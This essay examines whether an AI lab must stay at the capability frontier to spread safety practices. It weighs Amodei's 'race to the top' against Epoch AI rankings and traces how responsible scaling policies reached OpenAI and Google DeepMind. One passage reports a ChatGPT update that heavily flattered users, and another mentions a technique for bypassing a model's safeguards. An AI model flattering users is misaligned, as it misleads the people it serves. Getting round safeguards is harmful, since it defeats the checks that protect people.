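# Whether an AI lab must stay at the frontier to spread safety practices across the industry

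## The claim that safety practices spread from the leading lab

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world and also warns that such systems could cause a catastrophe. Its founders, who left the rival developer OpenAI and started the company in 2021, defend this partly by arguing that a careful developer at the front of the field can bring its competitors to work more carefully too, making the whole industry safer than it would otherwise have been. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this process the "race to the top". Whether it needs a lab at the front is largely a question of fact, and developers and governments have introduced enough safety practices since 2023 (ways of testing models, restricting their release or publishing results) to check.

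### How Anthropic and OpenAI have stated the claim

In November, Amodei (2026) gave the fullest recent statement of this claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which describes three ways that care at one company can spread to others. Other developers can adopt a safety technique once its inventors publish it. Responsible conduct attracts good staff, which gives competitors a reason to match it. Detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the industry. Amodei distinguishes these from a separate argument for being first, which is that a lab should rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

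Amodei writes that the race to the top "works better if you are the leading company", because a leader can push others harder to improve. He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. He also acknowledges the drawback that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

A few weeks before his November statement, Amodei made a similar claim in reply to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed inconsistent with its reputation for caution. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply, which Amodei posted on X on 21 October. He wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is ...", and that he had learned this lesson repeatedly. *I take responsibility* (Constantin,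 2026) reports the post as saying that the strategy only works at the frontier, which is a much stronger claim than Amodei made. His November statement also goes further than the post, because it attributes the advantage most of all to the leading company rather than to any company at the frontier.

Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic included computing deals worth $500 billion, a team designing the company's own chips, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a looser version of its safety policy. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei called the spending items ordinary business, but he also wrote that a good fraction of what Calvin criticised follows from the race-to-the-top strategy. If Anthropic must stay at the frontier to influence its rivals, the spending that keeps it there is arguably part of its safety work; otherwise, the spending needs some other defence.

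Calvin's eighth item is a much blunter form of the claim: "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin attributes the comment to Anthropic and places it after the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. In the list as Mowshowitz gives it, Calvin does not name the speaker. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes Amodei from the day of the signing, but for a different remark, that the accord was only "a start". Amodei did concede that Anthropic could have handled Calvin's last three items better, which include the "second place" comment. It is safest to treat the comment as Calvin's report of something Anthropic said, and to take Amodei's position from his own texts.

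The idea is older than Anthropic. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with the social impact of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It said that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This is a claim about effectiveness in general, and OpenAI listed spreading safety research across the AI community as a separate commitment. But the Charter also promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. This suggests that a lab could do some good from second place, though by joining the leader and not by setting an example. OpenAI issued new principles in 2026 that put less emphasis on AGI, according to index.vn's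 *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

This claim is often made alongside a related one about safety research. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI says that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. That may well be true, and it may be a good reason to have such models, but it doesn't show that competitors will adopt the results.

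### Three versions of the claim

People who cite a "race to the top" can be making at least three different claims, and evidence against one may not count against another.

The leader-only version is that a practice spreads only if the developer with the most capable models starts it. Read literally, "you can't do safety from second place" means this. Refuting it takes only one well-documented case of a practice that started at a lab in second or fifth place and spread from there to other developers. Amodei rejects this version outright in his footnote, so refuting it would not show that he is wrong.

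The frontier version requires a lab only to be level with the leader or no more than a few months behind, on the grounds that competitors ignore anyone further back. A practice that frontier developers copied from a lab a year or so behind them would refute it. Unlike the leader-only version, it implies that a lab can let others release first and hold back a finished model for some months without losing influence. The lab would then contribute less to the acceleration that worries Amodei.

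Amodei defends the gradient version, in which influence grows with rank, so that a trailing lab has a little and the leader has the most. No single case can refute this, just as one long-lived smoker does not refute the harm of smoking, so testing it requires comparisons. It would count against the gradient version if practices from trailing labs or outside bodies spread as fast and as widely as similar practices from the leader. It would also count against it if a lab climbed from well behind to the top and its competitors took up its ideas no more readily than before.

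The gradient version is the easiest to believe, because almost any advantage for the leader makes it true, but it also does the least to justify staying ahead. To conclude from it that a safety-minded lab should compete for first place, one has to know how large the advantage is and weigh it against the downside of speeding everyone up. Amodei's "hugely" is a claim about the size of the advantage, and in the October post he bases it on his experience.

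Governments and standards bodies don't fit easily into the three versions, which are about labs. A law that requires every developer to test its models is relevant to whether practices need a capable lab behind them to spread, and so to whether any lab has to stay at the frontier for that purpose. It doesn't show how much influence a lab in fifth place has.

### Frontier models, severe risks and safety frameworks

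A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* uses the phrase "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A model that met this definition in 2023 would fall far short of it now.

Severe risks are those that could do harm on a very large scale. Amodei names the usual three: someone using a model to carry out a cyberattack, someone using it to build a biological weapon, and its developers losing control of it. A different field deals with complaints about biased or rude answers.

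A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published its framework, the responsible scaling policy (RSP), in September 2023. According to Futurism's summary, Anthropic promised in that first version to stop training a model, and not to deploy it, if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. OpenAI published its own, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023.

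### Who led, and when

Ranking labs requires a measure of their models' capabilities. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Harder benchmarks are more informative about a model's general ability, and Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty with a statistical fit across all models. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

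The table shows the position at the end of each of five months, chosen for events discussed below: Anthropic's first RSP, the AI summits in Seoul and Paris, Anthropic's loosening of its policy, and Amodei's latest essay.

| Month | Most capable public model | Best model from another developer |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 (126.2) | Anthropic, Claude Instant (121.1) |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4o (128.8) | Google DeepMind, Gemini 1.5 Pro (127.2) |
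| February 2025 | OpenAI, o1 (142.7) | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.8) |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 (155.0) |
| November 2026 (scores of 1 September) | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) |

All the scores come from one Epoch AI dataset dated 1 September 2026, so the last row leaves out autumn releases. That row is also close to a tie, since a slightly earlier fit of the same index put GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. Most of the other gaps are no more certain. The 90% interval is 153.7 to 159.7 for GPT-5.3 Codex and 153.3 to 156.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, so it is fairer to describe Anthropic as level than as behind in February 2026.

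When Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023, however, its main model, Claude 2, scored 119.5, slightly below the smaller Claude Instant. GPT-4 had been on the market for six months, and Anthropic had nothing to match it until Claude 3 Opus came out on 29 February 2024. If a frontier lab is one whose best model is level with the leader's or a few months behind, and a near-frontier lab is one that trails by roughly six months to two years, Anthropic was narrowly a near-frontier lab when it published the RSP. A single release could also change its position. On 23 February 2025, its best model scored 134.3, more than eight points below OpenAI's o1. The next day it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which brought it within a point.

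Leads have been short since GPT-4. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, while the 17 models that took first place after it, up to June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even one well inside the margin of error, and many of the changes were from one OpenAI model to another. Based on the release dates in the September data, Anthropic spent about four months in first place before June 2026, 40 days with Claude 3 Opus and 84 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both in 2024. Any influence it had on its rivals outside those months came while it was behind the leader or roughly level with several other labs.

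Many developers are close to the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The real gap may be larger, since Epoch AI also notes some evidence that open-weight developers tune more aggressively for benchmarks.

The index may also not show a lead that a developer keeps private. Constantin reports that Amodei said in his October post that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. Anthropic may therefore have been ahead in private in February while OpenAI led in public. Competitors can hardly defer to a lead they don't know about, so "leader" should mean the developer whose publicly known models are the most capable at the time.

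### What to ask of each case

Six questions decide how much a given case tells for or against the claim.

1. Who started the practice? A lab may have been the first to adopt something that outside researchers or officials had already proposed.
2. How capable were the originator's models on that date? A government or a research group has none to speak of, which makes such cases useful: whatever spread from there did so without the help of a strong model.
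3. Which developers followed, and which did not?
4. How long did they take? With leads as short as seven weeks, the originator may have lost or gained first place in the meantime.
5. What else was pushing them? Candidates include a law or the prospect of one, a pledge at a summit, a request from a government, demands from customers and a public accident.
6. Did the followers change their conduct? A developer that publishes a matching document has adopted the practice on paper. It has adopted it in practice once it changes what it tests, withholds or secures.

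The fifth question is the hardest because labs can adopt the same practice one after another without copying each other. Suppose a lab publishes a test for biological-weapons risk in March and a competitor publishes a similar one in August. The competitor may have taken the idea from the first lab. It may equally have started work in January, when a government asked both labs for such a test, or have wanted to get ahead of a bill, or have listened to the same outside advisers. The publication dates fit all of these explanations, so they can't show which one is right.

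The record can also overstate the leading lab's influence, because dangerous abilities tend to show up first in the strongest model. The leader has to deal with each new problem first, and its competitors face the same problem some months later, when their own models catch up. Safety practices would therefore appear to spread from the leader even if the labs ignored one another. Practices that other labs didn't adopt add to this bias, since they leave little trace and seldom appear in a company's account of its own influence.

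Some kinds of evidence show influence better than adoption dates do. A follower may cite the originator or reuse its categories, thresholds or unusual wording. People involved in the decision may say why their company acted. Comparing developers that adopted a practice with those that did not can also help. If companies subject to a new law adopt the practice and companies outside its reach do not, although all of them could see the same example, the law was probably the main reason.

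Proof that one lab copied a practice from another doesn't show that the originator's rank mattered. Labs may copy a practice because it is cheap or solves a problem they already have, and they might have done so whoever had thought of it. Testing whether rank made a difference requires comparing practices that began at leading labs with similar ones that began at labs further behind.

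## How a lead could make rivals adopt a practice

Copying a competitor's safety practice takes money and staff time, so a developer needs a reason to do it. Amodei and others have suggested several reasons, some of which depend more than others on the practice coming from the developer with the best models.

### Recruitment and customers

Amodei puts the most weight on recruitment. He writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited came because of a particular responsible practice. When such candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) quotes an earlier version of this account from a 2024 conference, where Amodei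 said that after about five such refusals the other company "gets really sick of it" and soon has "a team that's doing the same thing".

Competition for staff can spread a safety practice only if candidates choose employers partly on safety and rivals respond by changing what they do. Some outside evidence suggests that candidates do care about safety. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in May 2024 to do much the same job, after criticising OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Fortune (2024) took the move as a sign that a commitment to safety could matter in hiring, alongside pay packages that reportedly reached $10 million.

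But people had other reasons to join Anthropic. A year later Fortune (2025), drawing partly on a report by the venture capital firm SignalFire, listed researchers' autonomy, flexible working, clear career paths and a model that developers liked. Money has since become a much bigger reason. Fore reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the price of Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026. Loyalty also isn't unique to a company known for safety. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, Amodei said several of his employees had turned down Meta, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers.

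The evidence that rivals respond is weaker. Amodei names neither the practice nor the company in either account. An anonymous employee of an AI lab wrote that they had seen people with job offers win concessions and had heard recruiters say that such requests influence a lab's strategy. This supports the general idea that labs listen to people they want to hire, but it is only anecdotal. There appears to be no firmer evidence, such as a study of hiring data or a rival's account of changing a particular practice because candidates had refused its offers.

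If recruitment works this way, the originator has to be a lab that people with offers from OpenAI or Google would seriously consider. Attracting them takes money, computing power and interesting models, which a frontier lab has and a well-funded near-frontier lab may have. The lab doesn't have to be in first place, since at the end of the month Leike moved, Anthropic's best model was behind both OpenAI's and Google's on Epoch AI's index.

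Amodei makes a weaker claim about customers, saying only that a similar dynamic "sometimes" exists. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) also suggests, without measuring the effect, that a reputation for safety will "probably" bring in customers and talent. The best independent evidence is Zou's *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. People who used both Claude and a competing assistant ranked Claude as more trustworthy in every comparison. But only 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Google's Gemini.

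Zou also found that people came to trust an assistant by using it, not through its reputation. This makes it hard for developers to earn trust through safeguards against severe risks, because ordinary users notice them only when the model refuses a harmless request. Constantin reports Amodei as saying that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company. In that market, at least, some customers are pushing developers toward looser safeguards.

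A lab's capability rank matters here mainly through its effect on sales. In June 2026 the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly equal in capability, yet ChatGPT had about eight times Claude's share of users. A rival worried about losing customers would presumably watch whichever company was taking them, regardless of where that company ranked on a capability index.

### Affordable safeguards and published methods

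A developer may avoid a safeguard because its managers expect it to slow the product down or annoy users. Another lab can prove them wrong by selling a competitive product with the safeguard in place. Amodei describes this as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible". The demonstration seems to need a frontier lab, since sceptics could blame a weak model's performance on the safeguard.

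Being in the lead could make the demonstration less convincing. Customers will put up with more from the best product than from one of several equals, so a leader that keeps its customers has shown only that a leader can use the safeguard without losing them. Competitors would learn more from a lab at their own level that used the safeguard and kept its customers.

In his October reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei cited examples from Anthropic's record that were "very costly to us commercially", including the biological safeguards and the delayed release of a model. Such costs are good evidence that Anthropic means what it says, but they also give competitors a reason not to do the same.

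The spread of a published method depends much less on its originator's rank, because any developer can use the method and it works the same whoever invented it. Commercial value probably matters more. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as a safety technique. The technique also makes chatbots more useful, so developers had good reason to adopt it regardless of who invented it.

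A lab's rank can matter earlier, while researchers are developing the method. Some problems may appear only in very capable models, a point OpenAI made when it said its best safety work came from working with such models. A method that has worked on the strongest model may also be easier to trust. But the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the frontier on average, so researchers outside the leading labs can do much of this work too.

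### Lawmakers and early warnings

A developer can also change its rivals' behaviour by helping to pass a law that binds them. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and calls for binding federal regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A company that builds advanced models can tell lawmakers which tests are practical. When it asks for a rule that will cost it money, lawmakers also have less reason to believe that the rule would ruin the industry. Any serious developer has both advantages, and a lab in third place probably has nearly as much of them as a lab in first.

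Leading also doesn't guarantee that others will welcome a lab's views. David Sacks, an investor whom President Trump had appointed as an adviser on AI, attacked Amodei's proposal as "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. He argued that it would handicap the United States against China (Fortune, 2026). In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) sympathizes with cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings about its own models as marketing, although he thinks its caution over its newest models may have been justified.

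Thompson was writing in June, days after the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both off for every customer. It believed officials were reacting to a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and argued that the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws. Anthropic had one of the strongest public models at the time, which drew the government's attention but did not lead the government to trust the company.

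Seeing new dangers early is the mechanism that depends most directly on being first. Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the strongest model, so its developer can build a safeguard, publish a warning and give competitors time to prepare. Amodei says Anthropic's biological safeguards are strong because the company saw worrying results in trials of how much its models help people with dangerous biology, and because it had blocked possible attempts at misuse.

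The warning time may be short. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, in April 2026. Constantin reports that by October, Anthropic was saying the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Other developers and the public therefore had about six months' notice, plus anything Anthropic had told people privately since February, when it first had models of this class.

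A developer can discover dangers early even if its lead is private, because it can examine a model that its competitors have never heard of. But a government institute or an independent evaluator could find the same dangers just as early if the leading lab let it test the model before release. The case for a careful leader is therefore strongest when a careless leader would neither look for dangers nor let outsiders look for them.

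### Why organisations grow alike

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell 2000, first published in 1983) explains why organisations in the same field grow alike even while their managers are trying to change them. One cause is coercion by governments and anyone else an organisation depends on. Another is imitation, since managers who can't tell what works tend to copy an organisation that seems to be doing well. The third is professional norms, which spread through shared training and people who change jobs.

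*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) describes these pressures at WNET, a public television station in New York. The Reagan administration had sharply cut the station's government funding, which gave it a reason to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Consultants, who spread a few standard models among their clients, advised it to replace its many small departments with a more top-down structure, and the station came to resemble other broadcasters.

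Of the three pressures, only imitation depends much on a lab's rank, and even then reputation may matter more than capability. According to *The Iron Cage Revisited*, organisations copy those they see as "more legitimate or successful", so a lab could be third on a capability index and still be the obvious company to copy on safety policy. Laws bind developers regardless of which lab started the practice, and researchers keep their professional standards when they move from a trailing lab to a leading one. Amodei's recruitment tactic relies on these professional norms, because it works only if enough candidates care about the practice.

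DiMaggio and Powell also proposed that organisations imitate each other more when they are unsure which methods will achieve their goals, and converge faster when they can see fewer alternatives to copy. Both conditions plausibly held for safety frameworks in 2023, when nobody knew which policies would prevent a catastrophe and few examples existed. But having few examples favours whichever lab publishes early, which need not be the lab with the best AI model.

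The theory may not fit AI companies. In a lecture also titled *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) restricts the three pressures to fields where competition is not fierce. Fierce competition itself makes organisations similar, because those that perform badly don't survive. AI developers compete fiercely on the quality and price of their models, but competition does much less to eliminate those that are bad at preventing catastrophes, since a lab can neglect its tests for biological weapons for years without losing a sale. The theory may therefore describe their safety policies better than their products.

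Simple counts of adopters may mislead. DiMaggio and Powell argue that once enough organisations have adopted an innovation, later ones adopt it for legitimacy rather than to improve their performance. If the same happens in AI, some labs might adopt a safety practice only on paper. Coercion can also look like imitation from outside. *Two Anthropics* offers shared regulatory pressure as another explanation for the similar safety frameworks at rival labs.

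### Rare catastrophes and unwilling developers

In April 2025 Steven Adler published the essay *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*. According to his Lawfare biography, he had led testing for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI. Even someone who accepts all the mechanisms above has two good reasons to share his caution.

Competition works best on faults that customers notice. That same month, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter its users so heavily that many of them complained, and Altman promised fixes within days. Even then the repair was not simple. Adler tested the model's flattery in May and called the results "extremely weird". Developers face much less of this pressure over catastrophic risks, because a customer can't tell whether a developer has cut the chance of a disaster from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, and most of the victims would be people who had never bought the product.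 Zou found that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human staff from reading their conversations, but that protects the users themselves, while a safeguard against a pandemic mainly protects other people.

Competition also can't force the least willing developer to adopt a safeguard. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model without safeguards, so if four companies adopt a safeguard and a fifth refuses, much of the danger remains. Competition for recruits puts no pressure on a company that doesn't want the same candidates, and a company can easily ignore another's good example. A single refusal matters less for accidents inside a lab, because each developer that becomes more careful removes some risk whatever the others do.

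Defenders of the race to the top can answer that nobody said it would be enough. Amodei calls the commercial pressure to cut corners "very real" and presents the race as a way to counteract it, but he also asks for laws that would bind every frontier developer. This fairly answers the charge that he trusts the market to prevent catastrophes, but it also narrows the benefit of leading. If laws must deal with unwilling developers, the benefit comes from spreading practices before the laws take effect, spreading practices that exceed what the laws require, and any help the leader gives in passing them.

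### How large the advantage has to be

A simple calculation with invented figures shows what someone would need to know to decide whether leading is worth it. Suppose a careful lab has three rivals, each of which poses one unit of risk (a fixed amount of expected harm) a year. The careful lab develops a practice that cuts a developer's risk by 25%. Its rivals adopt the practice after 6 months if the lab leads the field, but after 18 months if it is only near the frontier. Leading therefore gives each of the three rivals an extra year of the 25% reduction, which lowers total risk by 3 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.75 units.

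Suppose that leading also speeds up the whole field and so raises everyone's risk. If the careful lab carries one unit of risk a year too, the four labs carry 12 units over three years before any reduction. A 6.25% rise (0.75 ÷ 12) would cancel the gain. If the rise applied only to the risk that remained after each lab had adopted the practice, the break-even point would be 8%.

The table shows that the answer changes a lot with the assumptions. Each row changes one assumption and measures the rise against the same 12 units.

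| Change to the example | Units saved by leading | Rise in risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 6.25% |
| Rivals copy the near-frontier lab after 9 months, not 18 | 0.19 | 1.6% |
| Rivals never copy the near-frontier lab | 1.88 | 15.6% |
| A law makes every lab adopt the practice after 12 months | 0.38 | 3.1% |
| Rivals adopt mostly on paper, so the practice cuts their risk by only 5% | 0.15 | 1.25% |
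| The lab spreads two such practices, and their effects add up | 1.5 | 12.5% |

The last row favours leading, because a lab that spreads many practices may speed up the field no more than a lab that spreads one. The example also leaves out the option of staying a few months behind the leader. If rivals copied such a lab after 8 months, it would save 0.625 of the 0.75 units. Moving from there to first place would save only another 0.125 units, which a rise in risk of about 1% would cancel.

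Almost none of the calculation's real inputs are known with any confidence, including how much risk each developer carries, how much a given practice reduces it, and how much one more company competing for first place speeds up the others. Adding the labs' risks together is also questionable for misuse, where the least careful developer may account for most of the danger. The delay before rivals adopt a practice is easier to estimate, because developers usually publish their policies with a date. But the calculation needs the difference between the delay when a leader adopts the practice first and the delay when a lab further back does, and any single case provides only one of them.

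## How responsible scaling policies reached OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Safety frameworks are the best-known practice to have spread from one AI developer to others, and Anthropic counts this as a success. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced a 2026 revision, the company wrote that its original RSP had encouraged its competitors, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months.

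Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023 and was the first framework of its kind published by any company, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI policy research group GovAI. OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework three months later, on 18 December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, eight months after the RSP.

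The idea of responsible scaling policies came from ARC Evals, not Anthropic. ARC Evals tested other organisations' models for dangerous abilities and built no frontier models itself. In December 2023, it separated from its parent, the Alignment Research Center, and renamed itself METR.

In its RSP, Anthropic (2023) wrote that its commitments were in the spirit of a framework that METR and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano were developing. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic credited METR with "originating and spearheading" that framework. METR was therefore working on the idea before Anthropic published its policy, although METR's public account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), came out a week after the policy, on 26 September.

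METR was also promoting responsible scaling policies. It was consulting several parties about them and thought it realistic to hope that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. So METR, as well as Anthropic, was urging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write one.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of promises that if a model has certain dangerous abilities, the developer will not proceed until it has certain safeguards. According to METR, a good framework must state which abilities would be too dangerous for the developer's current safeguards, which safeguards would be enough, how the developer will test for those abilities, what it will do if a model has them before the safeguards are ready, and how outsiders can check whether it has kept its promises.

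One of METR's examples is a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer names that ability in advance, decides how much help would be too much, and tests its models at regular intervals. If a model exceeds that limit, the developer must not deploy it, even to its own staff, unless it is confident that no user can get this help from the model. The developer also needs to be confident that nobody can steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), since a thief could remove the safeguards. If its security isn't good enough, it should protect the weights as well as it can and develop no more models with that ability until its security is sufficient.

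Anthropic turned this outline into a working policy. It called its thresholds AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put its models at the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as completing half of a set of test tasks.

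Safety tests are hard to time because a model can become more capable during training and careful tests are slow. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It promised to test after every fourfold increase, and it aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the danger point. In the worst case, a model would reach the warning level just after one round of tests, and its effective compute would grow fourfold before the next. That would still leave a 1.5-fold margin (6 ÷ 4).

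METR expected the design to appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Someone who thought catastrophic abilities were far off could sign up expecting that the tests would not trigger soon. The design also required little change at first. Anthropic wrote that its commitments did not change how anyone was using Claude at the time, beyond the safety practices it already had. That gave developers good reason to adopt the practice, no matter who had gone first.

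### How the first versions differed

The table compares the three documents as their developers first published them.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; autonomous replication | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biological attacks; cyberattacks; speeding up AI research |
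| Thresholds | One safety level for the whole model | Low, medium, high or critical, scored separately in each area | Seven "critical capability levels", one or two in each area |
| When to test | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Continually, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning |
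| Security | At ASL-3, strong enough to stop most criminals and make theft costly for states | Stronger by the time any area reaches "high", with details left to the security team | Five levels of security, with no rule yet for which level applies when |
| When to stop | Pause training if security for the next level is not ready | With safeguards in place, no release above "medium" and no further development above "high" | Hold release or development, or take other steps such as more precise tests |
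| Oversight | Board approves changes; a designated officer reports to it every quarter | Advisory group recommends, management decides, board can overrule; outside audits | No named decision-maker |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for scoring each model twice, before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release a model that scored "high" for biological weapons if safeguards brought the score down to "medium". Under a similar rule, Anthropic could release an ASL-3 model once experts had tried hard to get dangerous help out of it and failed.

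The two companies differed more about when to stop training. Anthropic's policy required it to halt training if a model substantially raised the risk of a biological attack and the company could not already protect the weights. OpenAI also promised better security at "high" risk, but it would stop developing a model only if the risk was still "critical" after safeguards. A model's autonomy risk was "critical" if, for example, it could survive and replicate in the outside world or do AI research without human help. A model that could take a significant step toward improving itself was only "high" risk, so OpenAI could keep developing it. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz was very glad the document existed but thought its "critical" thresholds were too high.

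Google DeepMind (2024) gave itself even more discretion. If its safeguards weren't ready, it would put a model on hold "or implement additional protocols", which might mean only designing a better test. It called the framework exploratory and aimed to put it into effect by early 2025. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, published in October 2024, three members of its safety staff, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), agreed with critics that the framework contained no commitments and explained that the science was too immature for them. Each time another company adopted the practice, therefore, it weakened the most demanding part, the promise to stop.

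Anthropic's policy also left it little room to weaken its commitments because of rivals. METR had suggested that developers include an escape clause, which would let them relax a commitment if others did not keep a similar one. A developer that used the clause would have to admit openly that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic allowed itself an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, and wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. Anthropic loosened this position in 2026. The first version of OpenAI's policy had no escape clause.

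### Signs of copying

The shared outline of the three frameworks is weak evidence that anyone copied Anthropic, because METR was recommending that outline to developers in general. The frameworks also have several details in common, which are more informative.

Anthropic had divided the dangers into "containment" risks, which come from merely possessing a powerful model, and "deployment" risks, which come from its active use. Three months later OpenAI divided its safeguards into containment measures, for risks related to "possession" of a model, and deployment measures, for risks from "active use". METR's post also distinguished building a model from deploying it, but not in those words. Like Anthropic, OpenAI defined catastrophic risk partly as hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

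DeepMind's testing schedule resembled Anthropic's. Both companies based their schedules on a multiple of effective compute and an interval of three months, and described a "safety buffer" between the point where a model triggers a warning and the point where it becomes dangerous. Anthropic's buffer was a factor of six. DeepMind's was at least six, according to the forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. But DeepMind planned to test only after every sixfold increase, so a buffer of only six would leave no margin in the worst case.

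Other details suggest that OpenAI and DeepMind drew on METR's work. METR's researchers used the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. OpenAI and DeepMind used the same phrase in statements issued in late October 2023, a month after METR's post. Anthropic wrote of autonomous replication but left out "adaptation".

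DeepMind may also have learned from OpenAI. OpenAI's "high" threshold for biological and similar weapons covered two cases: a model that helps people with basic training create a threat, and one that helps an expert create a new kind of threat. DeepMind set one threshold for helping non-experts with known biological threats and another for helping experts with new ones. Anthropic's definition of ASL-3 did not separate the two cases. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* points out that DeepMind's levels also resemble OpenAI's scores because they apply to individual capabilities, while Anthropic's levels are broader.

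None of these matches is conclusive. METR offered developers a guide with sample wording for each part of a policy, so two companies that used it would have similar policies even if neither had read the other's. Anthropic's security commitments and DeepMind's security levels both drew on work at RAND, an American research institute. Several developers had also promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test for self-replication, so some overlap in risk areas was likely. OpenAI's policy also covered persuasion, which Anthropic had left out and which DeepMind was studying in October 2023.

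The evidence of shared wording is strongest for OpenAI's distinction between possession and use, and for DeepMind's testing schedule. People at both companies had probably read the RSP closely. That is a good reason to think Anthropic influenced how the companies wrote their frameworks, but a weaker reason to think it influenced their decision to write them.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already begun

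OpenAI has credited METR. The introduction to its beta framework recognised other organisations for contributing, "for example, via publishing Responsible Scaling Policies", and linked those words to METR's post, although Anthropic had published an actual policy a week earlier. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, describes the company's approach as drawing on the proposal "first introduced by METR" and on the industry's best practices.

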